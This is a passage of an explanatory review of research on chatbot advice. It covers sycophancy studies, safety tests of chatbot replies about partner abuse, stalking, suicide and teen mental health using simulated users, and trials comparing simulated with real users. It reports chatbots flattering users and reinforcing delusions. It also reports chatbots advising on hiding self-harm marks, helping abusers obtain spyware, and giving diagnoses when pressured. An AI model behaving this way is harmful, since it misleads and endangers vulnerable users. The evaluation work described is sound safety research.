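A bigger difficulty is that the comparison chatbot disapproved of the user, so the gap between the groups combines the effects of flattery and criticism. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) instead used a neutral chatbot that offered several perspectives without taking a side. In one experiment, 1,099 people blamed the other person no more, and considered that person's perspective no less, after a single sycophantic conversation than after a neutral one.

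That result suggests that criticism explains a good part of what Cheng's team found, but it isn't conclusive, because blaming the other person is not the same as feeling right oneself or declining to apologize. Cheng's team also found that readers often took "neutral" replies as agreement, so a neutral chatbot may differ too little from a sycophantic one to show an effect. If so, a developer can't solve the problem just by removing the compliments. The chatbot may also need to tell Leah's father that he should have let her explain.

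### Three weeks of agreement

In a longer study, Ibrahim's team randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, one that challenged them, or no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks on topics they picked from a list. The researchers designed the topics around questionable choices, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, where easy agreement could do harm.

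Over the three weeks, people in the sycophantic group reported slightly less satisfaction with their real-life social interactions than people in the neutral group (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). If we picked one person at random from each group, the one from the neutral group would be more satisfied about 56% of the time. The sycophantic group did not spend less time with other people or feel significantly less understood by them. Social satisfaction was an exploratory measure, not one of the study's main outcomes, so the finding needs repeating.

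The researchers think the chatbot raised the standard that friends and relatives had to meet. People in the neutral group felt 0.56 points more understood by other people than by the chatbot, while in the sycophantic group the gap was only 0.13. A shorter experiment with 592 people fits this explanation. After one sycophantic conversation, participants expected to need more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand them, and felt more strongly that they had already talked the problem through. The second effect could matter a good deal in a family, because if Leah's father feels he has dealt with the matter, he may never mention it to his sister, who remembers what he was like at 16.

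When 500 other people tried all three styles without labels, 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot every day for five days. Some of the chatbots received information about the user from a questionnaire or from summaries of earlier sessions. Repeated use, more than this personalization, changed how close people felt to the chatbot and how useful they found it. Before the main study, the researchers ran a two-day pilot with 119 people and noticed that the model sometimes escalated the emotion in a conversation, so they rewrote its instructions to prevent this.

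How much agreement is too much depends on what the user wants. Tseng and Liang (2026), in *Chat, Should I Leave Him?*, collected 90 prompts from 25 people who used AI for advice on sex, dating and relationships, and interviewed 17 people about how they used it. These users gave the AI roles including Interpreter, Therapist and Executive, and Akbulut and colleagues note that each role brings different harms and benefits. Someone who wants help interpreting a partner's curt text probably needs several possible readings of it, while someone who wants comfort on the night of a breakup may need very little pushback. Tseng and Liang's participants knew about sycophancy and had prompting tactics for getting around an AI's limitations. Their accounts don't show how well the tactics work, or whether less practiced users would think of them.

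### Friends and forums hear one side too

Friends also hear one side of a family dispute, and many of them take that side. Critics of AI advice should therefore compare it with the advice people would otherwise get.

*When AI Gives Advice* (Kumar, Chahal and colleagues, 2026) compared human and AI replies to 50 requests for help from r/getdisciplined, a Reddit forum about self-discipline. Each request was paired with its top-voted comment, another highly rated comment, and replies from GPT-4o and GPT-5. Teachers, counselors, fitness coaches and others who give advice in their work rated the four replies without knowing their source. Both models ranked above the best human comment, and the gap widened when the raters considered long-term benefit. GPT-4o beat the newer GPT-5 on every quality except sycophancy, where GPT-5 did slightly better.

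This is good evidence that AI advice can match or beat popular online advice, as judged by experienced readers. But problems like trouble getting up in the morning rarely involve a second person with a different account, and the researchers excluded distressing posts. They also measured how good the advice looked, and Cheng's participants thought the sycophantic advice looked better. The comparison is imperfect, since the raters here were outsiders with no ego at stake.

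The r/AmItheAsshole posts are a closer test of the objection. Forum readers had the same one-sided account as the models. In the 2,000 posts that Cheng's team selected, the readers decided that the poster was wrong, while the models affirmed the poster about half the time. A reader who has only one side can still disagree with it. Friends who know the other person have a further advantage because they can remember how the last quarrel ended or ask them. But that familiarity can also be a drawback, and a woman whose friends are all her husband's friends too may find a chatbot less partisan.

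### When the other person is dangerous

Advice to consider the other person's point of view is the usual remedy for sycophancy, but it can do harm in an abusive relationship. Cheng's team treated willingness to apologize as a good outcome, which makes sense for minor disputes in which neutral readers thought the participant was wrong. It would be a bad outcome for a woman whose husband hits her, and advice to see his side could keep her in danger.

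Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that models tended to put more blame on a narrator when they added a line in which she mentioned that most people thought she had overreacted, or that she had reacted this way before. They did not test cases of abuse. But an abuser may well have persuaded his partner of these things, and a chatbot that takes her self-criticism at face value could endorse his view of her.

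Researchers have tested chatbots on one part of this problem, technology-facilitated abuse, which means using phones, accounts, trackers and similar tools to monitor, harass or control someone. For *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse*, Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues (2026) collected questions about abusive partners from research interviews, Reddit and Quora. They put the questions to GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and two chatbots for survivors of partner violence, Ruth and Aimee. Researchers on the team, which included two people with formal training in victim advocacy, checked 268 replies against guidance from support organizations and other authoritative sources.

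The researchers found 86% of the replies inaccurate, incomplete or unsafe in some way. The share of unsafe replies ranged from 54% for GPT-4o to 74% for Aimee. Much of the danger came from omissions, including 88 failures to advise against tipping off the abuser and 80 failures to warn that a change could escalate the abuse. GPT-4o and Claude made such mistakes even with instructions to prioritize the victim's safety. The researchers also surveyed 114 survivors, some of whom called the replies "overwhelmingly long" and raised the same worry about escalation.

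*When Technically Plausible Advice Is Unsafe* (Tabassum, Dandekar et al., 2026) tested newer models with 50 questions from a Reddit forum on stalking. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two survivor-support chatbots, Ruth and HopeChat, answered every question. The researchers labeled a reply damaging if it recommended something that could increase the danger or destroy evidence, such as blocking an abuser at once, or destroying a tracker without first documenting it and planning for safety. They gave this label to 19.6% of the chatbots' replies, 17.3% of the relevant webpages and 13.3% of the relevant Reddit threads.

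Those figures do not show that Reddit is safer, and for stalking victims the forum was a poor alternative to a chatbot. The 13.3% is only four threads out of 30, so the true share could be anywhere from about 5% to 30% by Wilson's formula. The researchers also left out threads that didn't address the victim's question, and only 52% of the full set addressed it. More than a fifth of the questions drew at least one toxic comment.

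The drop from over 50% unsafe to about 20% damaging also does not show that newer models are much safer. Prakash's team counted missing warnings as unsafe, whereas Tabassum's damaging label applied only to responses that made a harmful recommendation. The graders also differed. Computer scientists, one with training in victim advocacy, assigned Tabassum's damaging label, while coders with social-work backgrounds helped rate empathy and attention to risk. In both studies, the chatbots for survivors were not reliably better than the general-purpose ones.

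The person asking for advice may be the abuser. Tabassum and colleagues excluded from their test 242 questions that seemed to come from people with abusive intent. Prakash and colleagues put such questions to their four systems and found that all of them could help a perpetrator. Two of them, Ruth and Aimee, answered two-thirds of the questions. Some requests were blatant, such as one for spyware that works on a particular iPhone. Others would be much harder to recognize, because a controlling husband can describe himself as a worried one and the chatbot has only his account to go on.

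Neither study covered whether to leave a violent partner or how to do so safely. On parenting, practitioners have rated two purpose-built tools, the College Parent Guide and MentiParent, but neither evaluation compared a parent's version of a dispute with the child's. There appears to be no published test in which family therapists graded chatbots' advice on separation or custody. This gap is serious because the two parents' accounts are likely to conflict on these questions, and a child has to live with the result.

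### Who else can read the conversation

Asking for help also leaves a record, which may be on a shared laptop, in a family account, or on a phone whose passcode a husband knows. Prakash and colleagues recorded 27 failures to mention search history, 19 failures to suggest using a safe device to secure accounts, and 16 cases of unsafe advice about shared accounts and devices. Chatbots suggested changing passwords on shared accounts 11 times, even though the abuser might control the account or notice the change. One of these replies was to a man who wrote that his wife was recording him at home around the clock.

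A victim may need to hide that she looked for help but keep the threatening messages as evidence, so clearing everything off the phone would not solve the problem. She may also need to keep using the old phone normally so that her partner doesn't suspect anything. A chatbot can't give sensible advice without asking who has access to the device, and it should ask before she types anything more.

How much privacy a child should have depends on facts the chatbot may not have. Suppose a boy uses the family tablet to tell a chatbot that his mother drinks, or that he has been cutting himself. He may not realize that his parents can open the history. The adults who could help him may never find out unless his parents read it, but if they do, he may stop confiding in anyone, and a parent who is causing his distress may punish him. An automatic alert to parents could therefore save some children but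 endanger others. None of the studies described here tested what happens after a child's disclosure.

People who never use the chatbot also lose some privacy. If Leah's father pastes her messages into it to ask what they mean, the company receives her words, and perhaps her friends' names and troubles, without her consent. On a shared account, a chatbot with memory, such as the one that Akbulut's team gave summaries of earlier sessions, might reveal one person's complaints to another. Even on a private account, it could use the father's version of Saturday night as context for his later questions about Leah.

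## What do tests with simulated users find in mental-health conversations?

Harada and colleagues used simulated families to suggest that advice would work, but in mental health, researchers mostly use simulated users to provoke replies that could hurt someone.

*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes SIM-VAIL, one of the most detailed tests with simulated users. Worrying replies were widespread, though less so in newer models, and they got worse as conversations went on.

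### How a simulated conversation runs

Each conversation involves three language models: the chatbot under test, a simulated user and an automated judge. Three psychiatrists on the team wrote the simulated users' profiles, starting from five vulnerabilities.

| Vulnerability | What the simulated user is like |
|---|---|
| Depression | Hopeless, self-blaming and withdrawn |
| Psychosis | Finds personal meaning or threat in neutral events |
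| Mania | Overconfident and impulsive, with little need for sleep |
| Obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) | Has intrusive thoughts, can't bear uncertainty, checks repeatedly |
| Insecure attachment | Fears abandonment and keeps testing whether others will stay |

The psychiatrists paired each vulnerability with six intentions to make 30 user profiles. The simulated user might want the chatbot to confirm a belief, approve a risky action, give reassurance that lets the user avoid something, become a close companion, agree that symptoms are nothing serious, or treat an extreme state as admirable. Each simulated user talked to each of nine chatbots three times, for 810 conversations in all. The chatbots, all released in 2024 or 2025, were Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and Meta's Llama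 3.1 70B.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 played every user, with instructions to stay in character while steering the chatbot toward a safety failure. It was not allowed to ask directly for instructions for self-harm, violence or crime, so any failure had to come from a less obvious request. Each conversation ended when the simulated user judged that the chatbot had failed, or after ten turns of one message and one reply each.

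Claude Opus 4.5 then scored each whole conversation from 1 to 10 on 39 dimensions. The analysis uses the 13 that concern mental health, such as reinforcing a false belief, inviting dependence, playing down danger and failing to respond to self-harm. One of them, "concerning behavior", serves as the overall measure, where 1 means none and 10 means clearly harmful. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also scored every turn separately.

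These scores don't measure how often ordinary users get bad replies, because the simulated user was trying to produce them. Weilnhammer and colleagues describe their results as a "risk floor", or minimum. But a simulated user that tries to get a bad reply with every message could just as easily make a chatbot look worse than it is in ordinary use.

### Which users got the worst replies

Risk scores were highest for simulated users with psychosis and mania, lower for depression and insecure attachment, and lowest for OCD. The chatbot's replies were worst when users glorified an extreme state, relied on it emotionally or wanted help with something risky, and safest when users only sought reassurance. Simulated mentally healthy users with the same six intentions had lower risk scores, so the intentions alone don't explain the risk.

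The chatbots' scores varied widely. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 1.02, almost a perfect score, and GPT-5 came next at 3.02. Grok 4 did worst. Except for Grok, newer versions generally did better than older ones from the same company.

Sonnet 4.5's result needs some caution because another copy of the same model played the users trying to trip it up. When GPT-5 played the users and judged the replies instead, Sonnet's average rose to 1.9, which is still lower than any other chatbot's score in the main test. The researchers describe this check only for Sonnet, so we don't know what the other eight would have scored with GPT-5. In a separate check, four models each judged their own replies about 0.9 points more leniently than the other judges did, but Opus 4.5, which produced the main scores, was not one of the chatbots tested.

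### Support that feeds an illness

The researchers propose that a reply can be good for most people but bad for someone if it strengthens the habit of mind that keeps them ill. They call this a "vulnerability-amplifying interaction loop". Two invented cases show how it might work.

Dana notices the same gray van outside her flat on three mornings and tells a chatbot that someone is watching her. The chatbot replies that her unease makes sense and suggests noting down when the van appears. Most people would soon learn from their notes that the van belongs to a plumber. But Dana has psychosis and tends to see personal meaning in neutral events, so she treats every entry as evidence. When she returns with a page of sightings, the chatbot helps her look for a pattern. Each reply was kind and fairly sensible, but together they have helped her build a case that she is being watched.

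Tom has OCD and asks a chatbot whether he could have hit a cyclist without noticing. It says he would almost certainly have felt it, which is true and would reassure most drivers. Tom can't bear the remaining doubt, so ten minutes later he asks about a bump he heard on another street. Each answer relieves him briefly, so he learns to ask again. His wife would eventually get tired of answering, but the chatbot will answer as often as he asks. A therapist would usually help him practice leaving the question open.

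SIM-VAIL's results fit Dana's case better than Tom's. Scores for OCD were the lowest of the five vulnerabilities, and rose mainly when the simulated user wanted to depend on the chatbot or get help with a risky action. Chatbots may handle reassurance-seeking well, but a ten-turn test is also poorly suited to detecting a compulsion in which someone might return to the chatbot forty times a day, and any single reassuring answer looks harmless.

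The type of failure also varied with the user, as the idea predicts. For simulated users with psychosis or mania, the judge tended to find overt problems such as stigma and endorsing harm to others. For those with depression, OCD or insecure attachment, it tended to find dependence, avoidance and too much reassurance. These results cover only what the chatbots wrote, so they can't show that anyone's illness got worse.

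### Longer conversations

In SIM-VAIL, concerning behavior increased over the course of a conversation, fastest in conversations involving mania and psychosis. Some conversations stayed safe throughout, some worsened gradually, some became concerning almost immediately and stayed that way, and a few recovered after an early lapse. Ending conversations after a failure doesn't seem to have distorted the scores much. When the researchers continued 766 conversations that had stopped before the tenth turn, the average score rose by only 0.23 points.

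The reason the scores rose is less clear. As a conversation goes on, the chatbot may become less cautious, or the simulated user may make more extreme statements. Rewriting single messages from either one to be calmer made the replies that followed safer, so both probably contribute.

Human testers had already noticed a similar decline. *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, published in 2025 by Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that advises families on technology, describes tests of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI. When a message stated suicidal thoughts plainly, the chatbots generally gave crisis resources and encouraged the user to tell a trusted adult. In longer conversations, where symptoms came out gradually, the chatbots often missed them. For example, they treated signs of an eating disorder as a stomach problem, and ChatGPT advised one tester on hiding the marks of self-harm.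 Common Sense Media gives no failure rates or model versions, so these tests can't show how common the problem was or whether it persists in current models.

Measuring the decline turn by turn has proved difficult. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm. Clinicians wrote the user's messages in advance, so this was a scenario-based test without a simulated user. Models scored 74.2% on single messages and 68.5% on conversations, nearly all of which had three user messages. The researchers don't attribute the gap to length, because the longer tasks may have been harder. They also asked clinicians to rate safety at each turn, but dropped that analysis because the clinicians' agreement was only 0.03, on a scale where zero is the agreement expected by chance.

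### When a simulated teenager pushes back

*SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, November 2026) offers a better way to isolate what changes a chatbot's behavior. The test copies a conversation at a chosen moment and continues each copy with a different message from the teenager, so the copies are identical up to that message. Suppose a girl asks whether she has bipolar disorder, and the chatbot replies that it can't diagnose her. In one copy she accepts this, in another she rephrases the question, and in a third she puts emotional pressure on the chatbot to answer.

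Twelve clinicians helped design the test, which used 983 versions of 106 scenarios. A language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, played teenagers aged 13 to 17 in 32,555 conversations with 18 chatbots, each up to 20 exchanges long. Another model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, scored the conversations against 22 safety criteria. In about half of them, the chatbot was told that the user was a teenager and instructed to prioritize safety, discourage emotional dependence and encourage the user to seek help from other people.

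When the teenager pushed back against the limit instead of accepting it, this made several kinds of failure more common. The table shows the increases in percentage points.

| Failure | Without teen instructions | With teen instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Helping with substance misuse | +11.9 | +4.0 |
| Giving a mental-health diagnosis | +11.8 | +9.9 |
| Giving medication advice | +9.7 | +7.7 |
| Giving a medical diagnosis | +7.3 | +4.5 |

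By contrast, when the teenager refused a suggestion to talk to someone else, failures to discourage emotional dependence rose by 17.6 points without the teen instructions but by only 1.6 points with them.

The overall failure rate was 43.3% without the instructions and 24.9% with them. A chatbot failed a criterion for a whole scenario if it failed in any of the copies, so these rates are not the share of conversations that went wrong, and testing more copies tends to raise them. In the comparison of teenagers who accepted and refused help, failure rates without the instructions were 19.9% and 23.7%, respectively.

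Fewer failures also didn't always mean good replies. On emotional dependence, failures fell from 54% to 15% with the instructions, but most of the improvement was in replies that only partly met the standard. The share that fully met it rose from about 4% to 18%. When a teenager hinted at suicidal thoughts without stating them, the chatbots failed to respond properly 52% of the time, with or without the instructions.

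Some chatbots write out their reasoning before replying. In the opening turn, this reasoning left out a warning sign only 1% of the time, but 30% of the time it mentioned the sign without treating it as a risk. This may be part of what went wrong, and it could also explain why chatbots missed hints in the Common Sense Media tests.

Identifying a risk helped little unless the chatbot also planned all the necessary steps. Replies failed 66% of the time when the reasoning missed the risk, 58% when it identified the risk but left out some necessary steps, and 14% when it included them all. Occasionally the reasoning included a decision to skip or delay a step, almost always because the teenager had already refused it. A good counselor also respects a refusal, but would usually look for someone else the teenager might be willing to tell.

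### Spotting a crisis and acting on it

In October, Nix (2026) reported in TIME that chatbots are good at spotting distress but frequently fail to refer users to resources. The research matches the findings that Rein and colleagues published that month, and the details of those findings are less alarming than the article's headline, *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*.

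For each of the 718 conversations, a clinician listed what a good reply should do and gave each item a weight from 1 to 20. A reply's score is the weight of the items it meets divided by the total weight. For example, a reply that meets items weighted 20 and 5 but misses one weighted 10 scores 25 ÷ 35, or 71%. The median model averaged 71%, and the best model, Muse Spark 1.2, scored 88.4%.

The models rarely moralized or wrote anything harmful. The median model did much worse at calming the situation, satisfying 46.0% of the weighted items, and satisfied 70.3% of those on directing people to help. In 35.3% of conversations where a model had fully recognized the crisis, it missed at least one item about help.

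A model could miss an item but still make a crisis referral, for example by giving a general emergency number when the clinician wanted a specific service. The researchers examined 200 of these cases and found that 94.5% offered some route to human help at some point, while the remaining 5.5% never did. In 82.0% of the 200, the final reply offered one. Multiplying 35.3% by 5.5% shows that models that recognized a crisis offered no route to help in about 2% of conversations.

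The models were less reliable at recognizing the crisis. They satisfied every recognition item in 36,337 conversations, about 68% of those where the measure applied, and did not do noticeably better when the danger was more urgent. One served model returned blank replies in 34.2% of conversations of an escalating type but only 0.8% of those about planning suicide. A test that counts any refusal as safe would have marked all of these blank replies as safe.

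The scoring also favors long answers, since a longer reply has more chances to satisfy an item on the list. Muse Spark 1.2's typical reply was 747 words, against a median of 320 across the models, and a simple adjustment for length moved the model from first place to seventh. Someone in a crisis may not read a reply that long, and the domestic-abuse survivors whom Prakash and colleagues surveyed also complained about long replies.

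### How good is the yardstick?

All these results depend on automated judges, so the researchers compared the judges' assessments with clinicians'. For SIM-VAIL, 27 doctors rated 375 single exchanges from 1 to 10. The judge's scores correlated with a doctor's at 0.49, where 1 would mean that both ranked the replies in the same order and 0 would mean that their rankings were unrelated. On exchanges that two doctors had rated, the two doctors' scores correlated at only 0.41.

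Weilnhammer and colleagues conclude that the judge is at least as reliable as an independent clinical opinion. That is a fair reading, but it sets a low bar. If two doctors correlate at 0.41, and their individual errors are unrelated, then even a perfect measure of the opinion they share would correlate with one doctor at only

√0.41 ≈ 0.64

The judge reached 0.49, about three-quarters of that ceiling. So it matches the doctors' shared opinion fairly well, and the larger problem is that the doctors agreed on so little.

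Random disagreement tends to cancel out over hundreds of conversations, so the finding that psychosis drew worse replies than OCD is fairly secure, but a verdict on a single reply is much less reliable. Averaging also doesn't remove a bias that the judge has in every conversation. Two automated judges, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, correlated at 0.91 on whole conversations, but they may agree partly because they were trained on similar text.

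The doctors may also have lacked the right expertise. Six were general practitioners, three had no specialty, one was an anesthesiologist, and the other 17 didn't disclose their specialty. The lead author, a psychiatrist, separately scored 270 whole conversations and agreed with the judge much more closely, at 0.73. But he had helped write the profiles and choose the dimensions, so his scores weren't an independent check.

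Clinicians agree more when the task is narrower. Spring Health, a company that sells mental-health services to employers and health plans, designed a test called VERA-MH that covers only suicide risk. The company's researchers proposed it in a concept paper in October 2025, and Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2026), in *VERA-MH*, expanded it from 10 simulated users to 100. Thirty are at high risk, 30 at medium risk, 30 at low risk and 10 at no risk, so the test can also catch a chatbot that flags suicide risk where there is none. Conversations last up to 30 turns. The simulated users can leave if the conversation stops being useful, and many did, apparently out of frustration.

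VERA-MH's judge answers up to 35 short questions, mostly yes or no, instead of choosing a number from 1 to 10. The questions start with the most serious failures and cover whether the chatbot detected the risk, asked about it, guided the person to human care, was supportive, and was clear about its limits as an AI.

| Test | What clinicians rated | Clinicians with each other | Judge with clinicians |
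|---|---|---|---|
| Weilnhammer and colleagues | Single exchanges, from 1 to 10 | 0.41 | 0.49 |
| Rein and colleagues | Final replies, against yes-or-no items | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Belli and colleagues | Whole conversations, using a series of short questions | 0.77 | At least 0.77 |

The SIM-VAIL figures are correlations, while the others measure agreement beyond chance, so they can be compared only broadly. For SAFE-Teen, the judge matched the clinicians' majority on 91% of decisions, but most of those decisions were about whether a criterion applied. On the 58 decisions about how good a reply was, agreement was 0.66.

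High agreement shows that people can apply a set of rules consistently, not that the rules protect patients, and Belli and colleagues acknowledge that experts have not yet agreed on best practice. The tests also conflict. VERA-MH marks a chatbot down for giving resources in an overwhelming way, whereas the scoring in Rein and colleagues' test rewards long replies.

VERA-MH also has a conflict of interest, because Spring Health helped write the test, used it to improve its own product and then advertised the score. In *How We Measured the Safety of our Mental Health AI*, Mathew, the company's chief product officer, reports that the product scored 76 out of 100, then 82 after a revision, and presents the result as a reason to prefer it to general-purpose chatbots. The revision may well have been worthwhile, since it gave users more support while they waited for a human clinician. Belli and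 colleagues themselves warn that developers could tune a system to the published profiles or report only their best results unless someone independent checks.

### Newer models

Recent models have improved most in the clearest emergencies, responding much better than older models to simulated users in obvious crisis. Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behavior, reported this in August 2026, based on more than 50,000 simulated conversations about suicidal thoughts, psychosis and mania. It compared 77 versions of models released between May 2024 and July 2026, and drew on anonymized information from OpenAI and Anthropic about how people use their chatbots.

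Fried and Mills (2026), in *AI safety gaps*, add that leading models had become less likely to encourage suicide explicitly or reinforce delusions, but most would still help with some writing tasks about suicide even when the user was clearly distressed. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reports similarly mixed results from the company Mpathic, which tested six models using 300 role plays about suicide that 50 clinicians had designed. The models mostly avoided dangerous answers but struggled when the signs were subtle or emerged over a long conversation.

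SAFE-Teen tested the most recent models of any of these studies, and it found that new models aren't necessarily safe. Without the teen instructions, failure rates ranged from 14.0% for GPT-6.1 Sol to 62.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The instructions helped every chatbot, but Gemini 3.6 Flash still failed 43.6% of the time with them, compared with 7.5% for Muse Spark 1.3. For some popular services, Mock and colleagues chose settings meant to resemble the free versions, since few people pay for a subscription.

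## Do results from scenarios predict what happens with real users?

SAFE-Teen measures how often chatbots fail when GPT-5.6 Terra plays a teenager. A real 15-year-old might write less, hide more or give up after two messages, and any of these could change the chatbot's replies. The failure rates therefore predict real use only to the extent that the simulated teenager behaves like a real one.

Several research teams have checked scenario tests against real people or rerun them in a different format. Some tests made chatbots look better than they are with real users, and others probably made them look worse, so subtracting a fixed amount from every simulated score won't correct the error.

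### Simulated users say too much

Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, directly compared simulated users with real people. They collected about 1,000 real conversations with chatbots, had a language model summarize each person's goal, and told simulated users to pursue the same goals.

Real people wrote an average of 150 words per conversation. Six simulators that worked from written instructions, using GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5.2 and Gemma 3, averaged between 309 and 2,102 words. The wordiest wrote about 300 words per message, compared with about 21 for a real person. A seventh simulator, UserLM, trained on real users' messages, wrote less than real people, averaging 90 words per conversation.

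Simulated users also tended to reveal more about their relationships, their past and their plans, and they praised the chatbot far more. Where a real person might write "cant sleep again, any tips", a simulated one might add that she is a 34-year-old nurse who started night shifts in March and has already given up coffee. The longer message is much easier to answer well, and the chatbot doesn't have to ask for those details.

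More detailed instructions made the mismatch worse. All three models wrote more words when given a persona tailored to the task than when simply told to act as "a human user", and their personal disclosures were less like those of real people. SIM-VAIL and VERA-MH also give their simulated users detailed profiles, so they may have the same problem, although Liu and colleagues didn't test them.

These figures are at best a rough guide to how people write when they are distressed. Only 62 of the conversations were about mental health and 93 about general health, while the rest covered subjects such as job applications and travel. The researchers chose conversations in which someone spent at least four messages on a single task. Someone upset about her marriage may have no task in mind and could easily write more than 150 words.

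### Why one realistic chat proves little

Suppose that 5% of real users' messages praise the chatbot, but 40% of simulated users' messages do. Any single thank-you looks natural, so an expert who reads one transcript at a time has no reason to object. The problem appears only when someone counts the messages across the whole set. Liu and colleagues measured such differences with a quantity called total variation distance:

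D = ½ × Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

Here pᵢ is the share of real messages in category i, and qᵢ is the share of simulated ones. In the invented example, the two categories are praise and no praise, so D is ½ × (0.35 + 0.35), or 35%, which means that 35% of the simulated messages would have to change category to match the real shares. For users' feedback to the chatbot, the actual distance was about 45% for GPT-4o-mini, 27% for GPT-5.2 and 7% for UserLM.

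Checks on mental-health tests have mostly relied on reading single chats. To choose a simulator for SAFE-Teen, Mock and colleagues had four clinicians assess 10 conversations by different candidates. The clinicians knew that all the conversations were simulated. This is a sensible way to choose between simulators, but it doesn't compare them with real teenagers. Belli and colleagues are wary of realism ratings in general, because it is unclear what clinicians should compare the chats with. Clinicians may know therapy transcripts best, and people are usually much more direct with a chatbot than with a therapist. Belli and colleagues also warn that a simulated user may behave like a stereotype of the person it is meant to represent.

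*PatientAct* (2026) compared four ways of simulating people with mental-health problems, each in conversations with the same simulated therapist. Patients simulated with existing methods were fairly good at staying in character and showing suitable emotions, but worse at deciding what to share and when to push back. This is a serious weakness in a safety test, because SAFE-Teen's chatbots gave more diagnoses and medication advice when the teenager pushed back.

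### The error can go either way

The most direct comparisons come from customer service. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 tasks, using the same AI agent. The simulated users gave more information at the start, complained less when things went wrong and resembled one another more than the people did. They also often rated the agent more generously afterwards.

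Simulated users can make a system look either better or worse than it does with real people. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated shoppers with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Tests with simulated users overestimated the agent's success on moderately difficult tasks and underestimated it on hard ones. The success rate also varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which model played the user. Simulated users were least accurate in representing speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English, so a test could look accurate on average and still be wrong about particular groups.

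These errors would probably differ in size in mental-health tests, because asking for help with panic attacks is very different from returning a pair of shoes. But mental-health tests could err at least as much in either direction. A cooperative simulated user can hide a chatbot's failure to ask questions, and one as provocative as SIM-VAIL's can exaggerate the chatbot's faults.

### The Oxford trial

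In *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice*, Bean, Rocher and colleagues (2026) describe their randomized trial, published in *Nature Medicine* in February. It tested whether chatbots help ordinary people make medical decisions. The 1,298 participants, all adults in Britain, read scenarios written by doctors, then said what might be wrong and what they would do, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. In one scenario, a student gets a crippling headache on a night out. The right answer is that he has a bleed around the brain and should go straight to the emergency department.

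The researchers randomly assigned people to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine. They also gave the scenarios to the models without human participants, as Scimex's *Medical decision-making not improved by AI chatbots* explains. Finally, they had a language model play the patient. According to VentureBeat's *Just add humans*, which covered an earlier version of the study, they told this simulated patient to use everyday words, keep its messages short and not draw on medical knowledge.

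| Who gave the answer | Named a relevant condition |
|---|---|
| The models alone | 94.9% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% |
| People using their normal sources | 47.0% |
| People using the models | At most 34.5% |

Simulated patients predicted real users' results better than the models' own scores did, but they incorrectly suggested that chatbots would help people work out what was wrong. Simulated patients with chatbots succeeded 60.7% of the time, compared with 47.0% for real people without chatbots. Real people with chatbots did worse than those without them. On what to do next, the models alone were right 56.3% of the time, but people who used them were right less than 44.2% of the time, no better than people without chatbots.

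Some of the loss came from what people typed. One participant, whose scenario described gallstones, mentioned severe stomach pains after a takeaway but not where the pain was or how often it came. Command R+ suggested indigestion, and the participant agreed. Bean and colleagues add that small changes in wording could produce very different answers.

More of the loss came after the chatbot replied. GPT-4o named at least one relevant condition in 65.7% of its conversations, yet fewer than 34.5% of participants' final answers included one. The chatbots often mixed good suggestions with bad ones, and people had trouble telling them apart. Simulated families like Harada and colleagues' are unlikely to reveal this problem. Many of the Oxford participants didn't take up a correct suggestion even though they had no conflict or shame to deal with.

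Exam scores were a poor guide as well. heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?* reports that in 26 of 30 comparisons, the models did better on multiple-choice medical questions than people did with the models' help. It also quotes Ute Schmid of the University of Bamberg, who finds the figure for the models alone somewhat misleading because people experienced with language models probably wrote the questions. She may well be right, but users' inexperience with language models is one of the things a scenario-based test leaves out.

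The trial also has limits. Its participants were acting out scripted illnesses, as The Decoder's *AI's medical skills are stuck behind a human bottleneck* points out. Someone with real pain knows where it is and might try harder to get the answer right. All three models are now old, and newer ones may be better at asking for the information they need. The scenarios were about physical illness, which people may find easier to describe than despair or paranoia. So the trial is strong evidence that simulated patients can mislead, but it doesn't show how far off SIM-VAIL or SAFE-Teen is.

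### Did the exam format cause the failures?

In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested how well it judged the urgency of 60 written cases. They wrote each case in 16 versions, varying details such as the patient's race or whether a friend had said it was nothing serious. ChatGPT Health had to choose a letter from A (monitor at home) to D (go to the emergency department now).

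ChatGPT Health chose too low a level of urgency in 33 of its 64 responses to clear emergencies (52%). In all 33, it advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. But the 64 responses came from only four written cases about two illnesses, asthma attacks and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous complication of diabetes). The asthma cases accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a separate check using textbook emergencies such as stroke and meningitis, ChatGPT Health chose the right level in all 128 responses.

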